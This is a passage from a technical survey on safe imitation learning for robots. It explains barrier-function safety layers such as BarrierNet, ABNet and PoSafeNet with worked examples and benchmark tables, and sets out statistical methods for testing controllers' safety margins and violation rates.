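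In a simulated navigation task, SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than an unconstrained learner (34.2 versus 49.2) but also a lower reward (5.3 versus 27.5). The human demonstrators it learned from did better than SafeQIL on both measures, with a safety cost of zero and a reward of 11.4.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function from recordings of the expert's states, without its actions (*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*). They treat the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe, and train the function to separate the two under a discrete-time barrier condition. In 20 runs on a small physical car, a policy trained with GAIL, an established imitation method, collided 10 times. With the learned barrier, the same type of policy never collided but reached the goal only once. A planner that used a learned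 barrier to choose its route reached the goal in 13 of 20 runs, also without a collision.

The barrier-trained policy had a low success rate partly because it was moved from simulation to a real car. But the method also inherently tends to be conservative, since it can classify a safe route as unsafe if the expert never took it.

#### From careful and fast examples together

Finding one careful demonstrator and one quick one is often easier than finding someone who is both. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) collect careful and fast runs separately, along with a larger set of unlabelled recordings. They use the careful runs only to estimate which actions are acceptable in each state. The policy imitates the fast runs as closely as it can within those limits, so it doesn't copy the careful demonstrator's slowness.

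They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to pass two obstacles, using 10 fast, 10 careful and 94 unlabelled runs by one operator. The robot reached the goal in all 10 trials, in an average of 16.9 seconds, and never came within the unsafe distance of an obstacle. A policy that cloned only the careful runs reached the goal in 8 of 10 trials and took 36.0 seconds. It was within the unsafe distance at 3.8% of the time steps, so cloning careful runs was again not enough to keep the robot safe.

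Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy confined to the estimated region avoids unsafe states with high probability. The network they train can't be confined to that region, because it gives every action at least a small probability. It exceeded the safety limit on 7 of 38 simulated tasks. The method also assumes that the careful and fast runs overlap. If the fast driver always cuts a corner that the careful driver never goes near, the recordings contain no fast route that the policy could treat as safe.

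## Building the constraint into the network

A safety layer is the last layer of the network and corrects every action before the robot executes it. It stays in the controller permanently, whereas Cao and Borrelli remove their filter after training. The layer is also there during training, so the loss compares the corrected action with the expert's.

### How the layer computes an action

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, describe a layer that works as follows:

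1. The earlier layers of the network read the observation and output a proposed action $\hat u$ and the gains $p_1$ and $p_2$.
2. The safety layer uses the robot's state, its equations of motion and these gains to write the barrier condition as a linear inequality on the action.
3. It solves a quadratic program, which returns the allowed action closest to $\hat u$.
4. During training, the loss compares the returned action with the expert's. Its gradient passes back through the quadratic program to the proposed action and the gains.

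Suppose a wheeled robot drives at 1 m/s past an obstacle with a radius of 1 m. The obstacle's centre is 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right, so the robot will graze the edge if it drives straight on. The safety margin is $2^2 + 1^2 - 1^2 = 4$ and shrinks by 4 per second. Let $u_1$ be the turn rate, positive to the left, and $u_2$ the acceleration. For $p_1 = 1.5$, the second-order barrier condition is

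$$2u_1 - 4u_2 \ \ge\ 4 - 2p_2$$

If the network proposes driving straight on at constant speed, $\hat u = (0, 0)$, the left side is 0. With $p_2 = 1$ the right side is 2, so the proposal falls short by 2. The coefficients are $A = (2, -4)$, with squared length 20, and the closed-form correction gives

$$u = (0, 0) + \tfrac{2}{20}\,(2, -4) = (0.2,\ -0.4)$$

The robot turns left at 0.2 radians per second and brakes at 0.4 m/s². With $p_2 = 2$, the right side is 0 and the layer would leave the proposal unchanged.

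This formula covers a single condition. For several conditions or motor limits, BarrierNet uses OptNet, Amos and Kolter's 2017 method for placing a quadratic program inside a network. BarrierNet can also learn how heavily to weigh a change in one component of the action against a change in another.

### How training changes the proposal and the gains

If the expert's action in this state is $(0.2, -0.2)$, the layer's output brakes too hard by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. A gradient step raises $p_2$, which relaxes the condition, and moves the proposal in the direction $(2, 1)$, parallel to the boundary of the allowed set. The proposal receives no gradient at right angles to the boundary, because the layer would cancel any small change in that direction.

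With $p_2$ fixed at 1, the closest possible output to the expert's action is $(0.28, -0.36)$, which has a squared error of 0.032. Once $p_2$ reaches 1.4, the expert's action satisfies the condition and the error can fall to zero.

When there are several conditions, the solver also returns a multiplier for each one, which is zero if the condition doesn't affect the solution. The solution and the multipliers satisfy a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these equations produces a linear system, and solving it gives the gradients for the proposal and the gains.

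### What this adds to filtering a finished policy

If a network copies the expert perfectly and is followed by a filter with $p_2 = 1$, the filter turns $(0.2, -0.2)$ into $(0.28, -0.36)$, which is already the best output for that gain. Training the network through the layer couldn't improve the result at this state unless it also changed the gains. For imitation on recorded states, the main benefit of training through the layer is therefore learning the gains.

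Training through the correction layer helps when the network can't copy the expert everywhere. A proposal of $(0.08, 0.04)$, which would speed the robot up slightly, also becomes $(0.28, -0.36)$ after the correction. This training doesn't penalize errors that the layer removes, so the network can use its limited capacity to reduce the others.

The drawback is that the network may propose unsafe actions without affecting the loss, so an engineer can't remove the layer later. If the action has only one component, as with the braking cart, the proposal gets no gradient while the condition is active. In the ABNet preprint, Xiao and colleagues suggest adding separate losses on the proposals to improve training.

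In their 2021 tests, Xiao and colleagues compared learned gains with fixed ones by training a wheeled robot on 100 demonstrations with an obstacle 6 m in radius. With DFB, whose gains stay fixed during training, the robot's path stayed far from the expert's and its commands jumped near the obstacle. BarrierNet, which learns its gains, kept both the path and the commands close to the expert's. When the researchers enlarged the obstacle after training, the robot still avoided it with either layer, because the radius is a parameter of the barrier condition. With the plain network, the robot drove its original path and hit the obstacle.

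#### Limits on the learned gains

The safety proof allows any positive gains that vary smoothly enough with the observation. Very high gains can still cause violations between control steps. An engineer can prevent this by capping the gains, for example with a scaled sigmoid as the output function.

A change in $p_1$ can also make $\psi_1 = \dot b + p_1 b$ negative, whereas in the proof it stays at zero or above. In the example, $\psi_1$ is $-4 + 1.5 \times 4 = 2$. If the network lowered $p_1$ to 0.9 at the next step, $\psi_1$ would drop to about −0.4, although the robot had hardly moved. The exact barrier condition contains a term for changes in $p_1$, but Xiao and colleagues set it to zero because their controller works in discrete steps.

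Safety also depends on the expert that the network imitates. In a traffic-merging test, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. When the expert drove exactly at this limit, BarrierNet could fall slightly below it between control steps. When the expert kept a greater distance, all ten trained BarrierNets stayed safe, while plain networks trained on the same data could still break the limit. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise against collecting training data at the limit.

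### When the state comes from a camera

The layer needs the robot's state, which a camera doesn't supply directly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to estimate it from images. The estimates included the car's offset from the lane centre, its heading error and the position of the obstacle. In simulation, the results were:

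| Controller | Crash rate | Minimum clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Without a safety layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| With the layer, estimated state | 28% | 0.55 m |
| With the layer, true state | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer removed about half of the crashes, and using the true state removed most of the rest. Crashes rose sharply with the error in the obstacle's sideways position, which the layer uses to determine whether the obstacle is to the left or right of the car. The researchers suggest that the last 3% may come from violations between control steps and from differences between the car's real and modelled motion.

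During training, the barrier condition often conflicted with the limits on steering and acceleration, so the quadratic program had no solution. The researchers therefore used expert actions that strictly satisfied both, dropped the limits during training, and restored them afterwards. An unfamiliar image can still produce a program with no solution.

The other problem is that the designer must fix the number of constraints in advance, while the number of obstacles on a road varies. Xiao and colleagues proposed reserving one protective disk for each obstacle the car might meet. Unused disks move beside the road, where they help keep the car on it.

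The team also drove a full-size car on a snowy test track, mostly with virtual obstacles. In one example, the plain network failed to avoid the obstacle and the network with the layer steered around it. They report individual drives like this one but no crash rates.

### Why an average of safe heads stays safe

ABNet combines several BarrierNets, called heads, to reduce the effect of noise. Each head has its own proposal and its own last gain. For one constraint at one state, head $k$ returns an action that satisfies

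$$A\,u_k \ \ge\ d - p_{2,k}\,\psi_1$$

where $A$, $d$ and $\psi_1$ are the same for all heads. Multiplying each inequality by a weight $w_k \ge 0$ and adding them up, with weights that sum to one, gives

$$A \sum_k w_k u_k \ \ge\ d - \Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_{2,k}\Big)\psi_1$$

The averaged action therefore satisfies an ordinary barrier condition whose gain is the weighted average of the heads' gains. In the wheeled-robot example, a head with $p_2 = 1$ returns $(0.2, -0.4)$ and a head with $p_2 = 2$ returns $(0, 0)$. Averaging these actions with equal weights gives $(0.1, -0.2)$, so $2u_1 - 4u_2$ equals 1, which is the value required at the average gain of 1.5.

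The argument needs these conditions:

- No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one.
- All heads use the same robot state and equations of motion. Their other inputs, such as parts of the camera image, may differ.
- All heads share the gain $p_1$, because $\psi_1$ depends on it.
- The robot starts safe, and $p_1$ is high enough that $\psi_1$ starts at zero or above.

The heads' shared $p_1$ is easy to overlook, but averaging heads with different values of $p_1$ can cause a crash. In one example, the cart starts 10 m from the wall, moving toward it at 4 m/s, with a policy that never proposes braking and no limit on the brakes. One head uses 0.5 for both gains, and another uses 3 for both. Either head alone keeps the cart from hitting the wall, but if the controller averages them equally, the cart hits it at about 0.1 m/s. Once both heads are braking, the average requires $a \ge 3.5v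 - 4.625d$. No two real gains have a sum of 3.5 and a product of 4.625, so this isn't a valid barrier condition, and the distance can pass through zero like the displacement of an underdamped spring.

This matters when engineers train the heads separately, which Xiao and colleagues recommend for building larger models step by step. Each head then learns its own $p_1$, so the engineers have to give all the heads the same $p_1$ before merging them, for instance by copying it from one head. They can learn the weights through further training or set each weight in inverse proportion to its head's test loss. With the second method, heads with losses of 0.01 and 0.03 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

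If some heads steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, their average can be safe but still fail at the task, because the robot may drive straight ahead and brake.

### Several constraints at once

Averaging doesn't help when constraints conflict, because every head's quadratic program then has no solution. The usual remedy is slack, an extra variable that lets the layer break a constraint but adds a penalty to the objective. The designer has to choose the penalties, and they determine which constraint the layer breaks.

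*Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merges the constraints into one, so that the correction has a formula again. It replaces the margins $b_1, b_2, \dots$ with the log-sum-exp expression $-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_j e^{-\kappa b_j}$, a smooth approximation of the smallest margin that never exceeds it. With $\kappa = 5$, two margins of 1 become 0.86, so merging makes the controller slightly more cautious. Merging doesn't create a safe action where the constraints conflict.

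PoSafeNet, by Wong and colleagues, lets the designer rank some constraints above others and leave some unranked. Such a ranking is a partially ordered set, or poset, which gives the method its name. The layer applies the single-constraint formula once per constraint, from the lowest priority to the highest. Because the top constraint's correction comes last, the action always satisfies that constraint, even if it breaks a lower one.

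PoSafeNet can apply unranked constraints in any order, so it has several heads, each with its own proposal and constraint order. The "hard" version learns to select one head, and the "mixture" version averages the heads' outputs. Training also adjusts a gain for each constraint, but these gains are the same in every state, unlike BarrierNet's.

Applying corrections one at a time can miss an action that satisfies everything. Suppose the wheeled robot may turn left at no more than 0.1 radians per second because of a wall:

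| Method | Turn rate | Acceleration | Obstacle condition | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit first, obstacle last | 0.2 | −0.4 | Satisfied | Broken |
| Obstacle first, turn limit last | 0.1 | −0.4 | Broken | Satisfied |
| Quadratic program | 0.1 | −0.45 | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The two corrections conflict because avoiding the obstacle requires a left turn, which the limit restricts. Wong and colleagues prove that unranked constraints don't interfere if their coefficient vectors satisfy $A_i \cdot A_j \ge 0$ and some action satisfies both constraints. They designed their navigation and arm tasks to meet these conditions. The driving task may not meet them, so the evidence for safety there is experimental.

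The formula also contains no motor limits. It always returns an action, but the robot may be unable to carry it out.

### PoSafeNet's tests

Wong and colleagues compared PoSafeNet with plain networks, DFB, BarrierNet and ABNet on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs per controller. For the wheeled robot and the arm, they report an MSE that measures the distance from a reference path during the run. Because this is a tracking error, it can't be compared with the imitation errors in the ABNet preprint.

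#### A wheeled robot with three obstacles

The expert obeyed all three obstacle constraints in its 184 training demonstrations. In the table, a run counts as feasible if the layer's solver found an action at every step.

| Controller | Feasible runs | Worst-case margin | Path error | Final distance to goal | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | −81.00 | 572 | 26.57 | 0.028 s |
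| DFB, no slack | 78% | −80.78 | 0.0850 | 19.43 | 5.52 s |
| DFB, slack | 100% | 0.144 | 0.0247 | 15.40 | 6.57 s |
| BarrierNet, no slack | 44% | −43.99 | 0.0196 | 7.81 | 7.09 s |
| BarrierNet, slack | 83% | −0.00002 | 0.0327 | 14.05 | 7.54 s |
| ABNet, no slack | 35% | −61.28 | 0.0945 | 13.14 | 36.37 s |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 1.63 | 0.0292 | 12.41 | 1.51 s |
| PoSafeNet, hard | 100% | 0.00 | 0.0203 | 10.95 | 0.276 s |

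BarrierNet without slack had the lowest path error and finished closest to the goal, but it went deep into an obstacle and its solver failed in 56 of the 100 runs. An engineer who ranked the controllers by tracking accuracy would have chosen it. The table has no row for ABNet with slack because its training didn't converge.

With all three obstacle constraints active at once, the layers that solve a quadratic program without slack often found no solution. Adding slack helped a lot, and DFB with slack was feasible and safe in every run. It also had a lower path error than PoSafeNet's mixture, but PoSafeNet was faster and finished closer to the goal.

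A run has about 360 steps, so ABNet needed roughly 100 milliseconds per step, BarrierNet 20 and the hard PoSafeNet less than 1. A controller that needs 100 milliseconds per step can update its commands at most ten times a second. The 2025 version of ABNet by Xiao and colleagues has an explicit formula, but Wong and colleagues say the formula covers at most two linear constraints, so they used the slower solver here.

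The hard version's worst-case margin of 0.00 means the robot touched the edge of an obstacle. BarrierNet with slack crossed the edge by a negligible amount. The main difference between the two is that BarrierNet's solver failed in 17% of runs.

#### An arm with joint limits

The two-link arm had to keep its tip out of an obstacle and the angle between its links within limits. The angle limits had priority over avoiding the obstacle.

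| Controller | Feasible runs | Worst-case margin to obstacle | Largest joint-limit violation | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100% | −12.04 | 0.198 | 0.00964 |
| DFB, no slack | 100% | −14.99 | 0.326 | 0.404 |
| DFB, slack | 100% | −14.84 | 0.00005 | 0.386 |
| BarrierNet, no slack | 100% | −9.63 | 0.251 | 0.0133 |
| BarrierNet, slack | 100% | −4.07 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| ABNet, no slack | 76% | −14.35 | 0.838 | About $10^{116}$ |
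| ABNet, slack | 84% | 31.03 | 0.837 | 4.20 |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 0.199 | 0 | 0.00908 |
| PoSafeNet, hard | 100% | 0.018 | 0 | 0.0104 |

PoSafeNet's mixture had a path error of 9.08 × 10⁻³ and broke neither constraint, while the plain network had an error of 9.64 × 10⁻³ and broke both. This shows that the mixture could obey both constraints without tracking the path less accurately. The 6% difference in error is well within the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that the layer improves tracking.

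ABNet with slack has the highest obstacle margin in the table, but only because the arm was far from its path. The arm finished an average of 9.48 from its target, compared with 0.361 for PoSafeNet's mixture.

BarrierNet without slack broke both constraints even though its solver returned an action at every step. Wong and colleagues say that tight joint limits can cause numerical instability and leftover violations in layers of this type.

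#### A car that has to leave its lane

In the driving test, the car had to get past two parked vehicles. Avoiding a collision had priority over staying in the lane.

| Controller | Passed | Worst-case margin | Mean distance from lane centre | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 15% | −33.63 | 0.396 m | 2% |
| DFB, no lane constraint | 100% | 13.11 | 1.514 m | 38% |
| DFB, lane constraint | 100% | 12.36 | 1.509 m | 38% |
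| BarrierNet, no lane constraint | 100% | −0.17 | 1.364 m | 29% |
| BarrierNet, lane constraint | 0% | −44.87 | 0.939 m | 0% |
| ABNet, no lane constraint | 100% | 5.65 | 1.232 m | 31% |
| ABNet, lane constraint | 25% | −46.16 | 1.174 m | 7% |
| PoSafeNet, mixture | 100% | 1.23 | 1.028 m | 20% |
| PoSafeNet, hard | 100% | 2.73 | 1.404 m | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, priorities reversed | 41% | −24.42 | 0.989 m | 0% |

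After the lane constraint was added, BarrierNet went from passing the vehicle every time to crashing every time. Its car never left the lane, even when it had to leave to get round the vehicle. When Wong and colleagues reversed PoSafeNet's priorities, that car also never left its lane, and it crashed in 59% of runs. The order of the constraints therefore matters a great deal, although DFB passed the vehicle every time without ranking them. DFB's car crossed the lane boundary about as often with the lane constraint as without it.

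The plain network stayed closest to the lane centre but usually crashed. PoSafeNet's mixture spent the least time outside the lane among the controllers that always passed.

#### Differences from the earlier papers

BarrierNet and ABNet do much worse on the first two tasks than in their own papers, where neither entered the obstacle. The new tasks are harder because they combine several constraints. The arm also had fewer training demonstrations, 160 compared with 1,000 in the ABNet preprint, and ABNet had 5 heads instead of the preprint's 10 or 100.

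However, BarrierNet got past the parked car more often here, in 100% of runs when it had no lane constraint, compared with 33% in the ABNet preprint. Wei Xiao and Daniela Rus worked on all of these papers, so the differences probably don't come from unfamiliarity with the older methods. An engineer should expect a safety layer's results to depend heavily on the task and the training, and should retest the layer whenever a constraint is added.

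### Why a layer can raise imitation error

Projecting a policy's action onto a convex safe set that contains the expert's action can't increase the policy's squared error. But in the ABNet preprint, BarrierNet's error on the wheeled robot was twice the plain network's. The projection result compares one policy before and after correction, whereas BarrierNet and the plain network were trained separately. Training through a safety layer can end in a worse solution, which may explain the higher error.

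Like a filter, a layer can also raise the error when the expert's action lies outside the allowed set, the state estimate is wrong, or the layer weights the action's components differently from the MSE. In PoSafeNet's arm task, for example, the expert obeyed the obstacle constraint but ignored the joint limits, so a network that stays within those limits has to depart from the expert wherever the expert's actions violate them.

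An engineer can separate these causes by feeding the expert's action into the trained layer as the proposal at each held-out state. If the layer leaves the expert's action unchanged, the extra error comes from the network's proposals. If the layer changes it, the gains are too cautious, the state estimate is wrong or the expert breaks the constraint. Repeating the test with the true state shows how much of the change comes from the estimate.

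The error of the proposals alone is a less useful measure, because it includes mistakes that the layer removes.

### Layers for hundreds of actions

The standard way of differentiating a quadratic program requires solving a linear system at every step of training, and the work grows with the cube of the number of actions and constraints. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind typically handled at most 16 state variables. Its method handles 1,200 state variables and 400 actions, for a group of 100 four-rotor drones.

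A loop of two simple corrections replaces the solver. One moves the current solution onto the constraint equations, and the other resets any negative slack to zero. The loop repeats until the solution stops changing. Only the last repetition is differentiated, which avoids solving the linear system. The resulting gradient is approximate, but following it provably still reduces the cost under certain assumptions.

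One of these assumptions is that the constraints' coefficient vectors are linearly independent. If they are, and the actions have no limits, some action always satisfies every constraint. The proof therefore doesn't cover the conflicts that PoSafeNet was built to handle.

The table compares the method with CVXPYLayers, standard software that computes exact gradients. The final cost measures how far the robots end up from their targets. Single and double integrators are simple robots. The controller sets the speed of a single integrator and the acceleration of a double integrator.

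| Robots | States, actions | Final cost, Li and colleagues | Final cost, CVXPYLayers | GPU memory, Li and colleagues | GPU memory, CVXPYLayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 double integrator | 4, 2 | 0.0049 | 0.0013 | 23 MB | 29 MB |
| 6 double integrators | 24, 12 | 0.0132 | 0.0006 | 36 MB | 40 MB |
| 50 single integrators | 150, 150 | 0.749 | 0.128 | 565 MB | 122 MB |
| 5 drones | 60, 20 | 0.123 | Failed | 38 MB | 113 MB |
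| 30 drones | 360, 120 | 0.182 | Failed | 235 MB | 2,240 MB |
| 100 drones | 1,200, 400 | 1.66 | Failed | 1,998 MB | Over 16 GB |

CVXPYLayers reached a lower final cost wherever it worked, and a modified version also reached a lower cost, 0.032, with five drones. Exact gradients are therefore the better choice for a single robot with a few actions. The approximate method becomes necessary at around 30 drones, where both versions of CVXPYLayers failed. The barrier values stayed above zero throughout the tests.

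Li and colleagues trained on a control cost summed over whole runs, without an expert, so their results don't measure imitation error. This training allows a fuller form of anticipation, because the network can learn to steer early to reduce the correction needed later. A loss on separate recorded states doesn't reward that.

Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, avoid run-time corrections by training a controller through a model of the robot, with a barrier condition in the loss. They prove that the controller obeys its constraints after training on enough samples, provided that a suitable sequence of actions exists from every safe starting state and certain other conditions hold. In their simulations, violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew. The proof relies on training through the robot's equations of motion,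 so it doesn't apply to behaviour cloning.

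## Testing a controller for both accuracy and safety

Neither a low held-out error nor a proof shows that a policy is safe on a particular robot, so the engineer has to let each candidate drive and measure its safety margin. The engineer should set the pass rule before testing, because someone who has already seen the results can easily choose a definition of "safe" that their favourite model meets.

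### Step 1: Fix the pass rule before training

The rule needs a constraint, a unit and a tolerated violation rate. For a round obstacle, the distance in metres from the robot's body to the obstacle's edge is easier to judge than a margin in squared metres. The tolerated rate has to reflect how the robot will be used. A robot that makes 200 runs a day and violates its constraint in 1% of them averages two violations a day.

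The tolerated rate determines how many test runs the engineer needs. If a policy violates the constraint with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test can't rule out at 95% confidence. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues give it as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent runs, none with a violation | The true rate could still be as high as |
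|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test that allows no violations also rejects many policies that meet the safety limit. To support a 1% limit on the violation rate, the engineer needs 299 runs without a violation. A policy with a true rate of 0.5% meets the limit but passes this test only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time. The engineer can support the same limit with a longer test that allows one violation in 473 runs, or two in 628. The policy with the 0.1% rate passes the 473-run test 92% of the time.

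The engineer must choose the number of runs in advance. If the engineer keeps adding runs after an early violation until the result passes, the real confidence is lower than 95%. Testing many candidates has a similar effect. If ten policies each violate the constraint in exactly 1% of runs, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a violation is about 40%. The selected policy therefore needs a second test on fresh runs.

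### Step 2: Vary the starts and add realistic errors

The test should vary the robot's starting position, heading and speed, and the position of the obstacles. *LaWanle*, a study of turning by Gao and colleagues, tested each turn in one simulator from eight starts. The first start was 25 metres before the junction. Six more changed it by moving the car half a metre to either side, turning it 3 degrees to either side, or making it 1 m/s faster or slower. The eighth was 40 metres from the junction. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41% of the turns, and one model did so on 69%, a variation that a test with one start per turn would have missed.

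The test also needs to include sensor noise, pushes, and conditions that differ from the robot's model, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *RoboVAST*, did part of this for simulated indoor robots. They added random noise to the laser scanner, dropped some of its readings, and varied the maps, routes and obstacles. They ran each of 5,480 configurations 20 times to distinguish systematic failures from chance ones. A configuration that passes all 20 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

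#### Runs that are not independent

The formula in step 1 uses the number of independent runs, and repeats of one situation aren't independent evidence about other situations. The best model on the eight-start turns passed 68% of them, and *LaWanle* reports a 95% interval of 51 to 83%. If all 792 combinations of turn and start were independent, the interval would be about 65 to 71%. The published interval is about as wide as 33 independent runs would give, probably because runs from different starts of the same turn tend to succeed or fail together.

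The *Physical AI* survey warns that runs on physical robots can also be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or follow one another without a break. The engineer should therefore draw a new start, a new obstacle layout and new noise for every run that counts towards the bound.

#### Simulators that disagree with the robot

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned a vision–language–action model on a standard set of manipulation tasks, and it succeeded in 97.65% of runs in that benchmark's simulator. The same model failed all 68 industrial scenarios in a second simulator.

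Some runs must therefore be done on the robot, which is expensive. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a way to compute confidence intervals from a few real runs and many simulated ones. These intervals are for a policy's mean performance, so they can be used for the share of runs with a violation but not for the worst-case margin.

### Step 3: Check the margin between control steps

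Violations can occur between control steps, so the tester should check the margin more often than the controller acts. Kim's simulator computes the physics 60 times a second and the controller acts 20 times a second, so a tester can check the margin three times per command.

Even then, the recorded minimum can be too high. If the distance to the obstacle changes by at most $v$ metres per second and the checks are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the true minimum can be lower by up to

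$$\frac{v\,\Delta t}{2}$$

because the robot needs half the interval to approach and half to retreat. At 4 m/s, this is 10 cm with 20 checks a second and about 3 cm with 60. The tester should subtract it from the recorded minimum before deciding whether the run was clean.

The margin should be calculated from the simulator's true state. If it were calculated from the policy's own estimate, a policy that misjudged its distance from the wall would hide the violation. On the robot, an independent measurement such as motion capture can replace the true state.

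### Step 4: Search for bad cases

Random runs estimate how often the robot violates its constraint, but they can easily miss a rare combination of speed, load and obstacle position. Kim searched in two stages, first running 20,000 simulated grasping attempts spread evenly over properties such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles, then running 10,000 more where the success rate had been between 30 and 70%. The search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

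A policy that is nearly ready for use may have no region with a success rate that low. The safety margin is then a better guide, because it measures how close a clean run came to a violation. The engineer can take the runs with the smallest margins, slightly change the start, the obstacle or the noise, and keep the changes that reduce the margin. Kim also describes adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement learner searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

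The results of a search must not be counted in the violation rate. Kim's controller for one arm failed in 67% of the evenly spread attempts and 36% of the targeted ones. Neither figure is the failure rate in a factory, where loads and friction are distributed differently. If the search finds a violation, the engineer can fix the policy or restrict its use, for example with a lower top speed. After a fix, the random test has to start over.

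*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three ways to judge whether testing is complete: the estimated probability of failure, how well the tests cover the possible disturbances, and how well they cover the states the system can reach. A few hundred random runs without a failure help estimate the probability of failure, but they may cover the disturbances and reachable states poorly.

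### Step 5: Reject unsafe models, then compare the rest

Kim's test requires a policy to meet all five thresholds: no collisions, at least 92% successful grasps, and limits on dropped objects, missed grasps and time per cycle. If policies were judged only by a weighted total, one could make up for collisions with accuracy. However, a policy that meets the collision threshold could still collide in real use. If the 68 industrial scenarios were random draws from real use, 68 runs without a collision would still be compatible with a collision rate of 4.3%.

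Differences between the remaining models are often small. Success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 runs each may differ only by chance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test, which lets the engineer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 70% fewer runs than one with a fixed number of runs. Scoring how far each run progressed also distinguished models faster than scoring only success or failure.

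These figures belong together in the report, because each is easy to misread alone:

| Figure | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Imitation error | Whether errors point towards the obstacle, and what happens once the robot leaves the expert's path |
| Share of runs with a violation | How deep the violations were, and how many runs the share is based on |
| Worst-case margin | Whether one run or most runs came that close |
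| Depth of violation | How often violations happened, and near misses |
| Task completion | Violations on the way, unless the definition of success excludes them |
| Share of steps a filter changed | How large the corrections were, and whether the policy is safe without them |

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting a clear definition of success and the starting conditions, including whether they resemble those in the training data. It also recommends reporting whether the policies alternated in one session or ran on different days, because a change in lighting between days could be mistaken for a difference between the policies.

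### An invented example with three models

Suppose a wheeled robot has to pass a post and reach a dock. The engineer requires it to reach the dock in at least 90% of runs and to have no safety violations in 300 runs, which limits the true violation rate to about 1%. The models and all the numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation error (MSE) | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
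| Runs with a violation | 21 of 300 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Smallest distance to the post | −0.06 m | 0.48 m | 0.05 m |
| Typical depth of a violation | 0.02 m | None | None |
| Runs that reached the dock | 98% | 32% | 95% |
| Steps the filter changed | No filter | 41% | 3% |

Model A copies the expert best and reaches the dock most often, but it fails the safety rule. Its violations are shallow, so a filter that treats the post as slightly larger than it is might prevent them. Adding the filter would create a new controller, which would need its own 300 runs.

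Model B never comes near the post, but it stops in front of it in most runs, as BarrierNet did in the driving test. The filter changes 41% of the model's steps, which suggests that the policy keeps commanding forward motion and the filter blocks it.

Model C passes both parts of the rule, although its imitation error is nearly twice model A's. If the robot drives at up to 1 m/s and the tester checks the distance 60 times a second, the true minimum could be 4.2 cm instead of the recorded 5 cm, but it would still be positive. The engineer should choose model C and confirm the choice with 300 fresh runs. The engineer would have picked model A by comparing only imitation error, or model B by comparing only worst-case margin.

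### Why a worst-case margin needs a run count

Suppose the smallest distance to an obstacle in each run follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The worst result then depends heavily on how long the engineer keeps testing:

| Runs | Expected worst-case distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 m |
| 100 | 0.25 m |
| 1,000 | 0.03 m |
| 10,000 | −0.16 m |

Every row shows the same policy, which violates the constraint in about one run in 2,300. So if one policy has a worst case of 0.25 m in 100 runs and another has a worst case of 0.03 m in 1,000 runs, that difference is no reason to prefer the first.

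The formula for clean runs also applies to the worst case. After $n$ independent runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about $3/n$ of future runs will go below the smallest margin seen, though this doesn't limit how far below they go. *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) uses the same reasoning but allows only a one-in-a-million chance of error. At that level, 300 runs support a limit of 4.5%, compared with about 1% at 95% confidence. The paper tested its bound in 100 trials with simulated teams of three or four robots. In every trial, the share of 1,000 new runs that went below the smallest margin was under the bound.

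### Why one network says little about the next

Three hundred runs with one network measure only that network's violation rate. An engineer who retrains the network with a different random seed gets a different controller, whose violation rate can be several times higher or lower, as in Cao and Borrelli's racing tests.

Papers often report results from several seeds without retraining the network. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), for example, uses ten "rollout seeds", with 30 episodes per seed, to set the starting conditions of its tests, and distinguishes them from the seeds used in training. Using more rollout seeds gives a better estimate of the same network's performance.

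To evaluate the training method, the engineer has to treat each trained network as one sample. If six networks trained with different seeds all pass, up to 39% of future training runs could still produce a network that fails, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 networks, all of which must pass. Most teams can't train that many, so they should test the exact network they will install, freeze its weights, and repeat the test whenever they retrain.

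### What a formal guarantee adds

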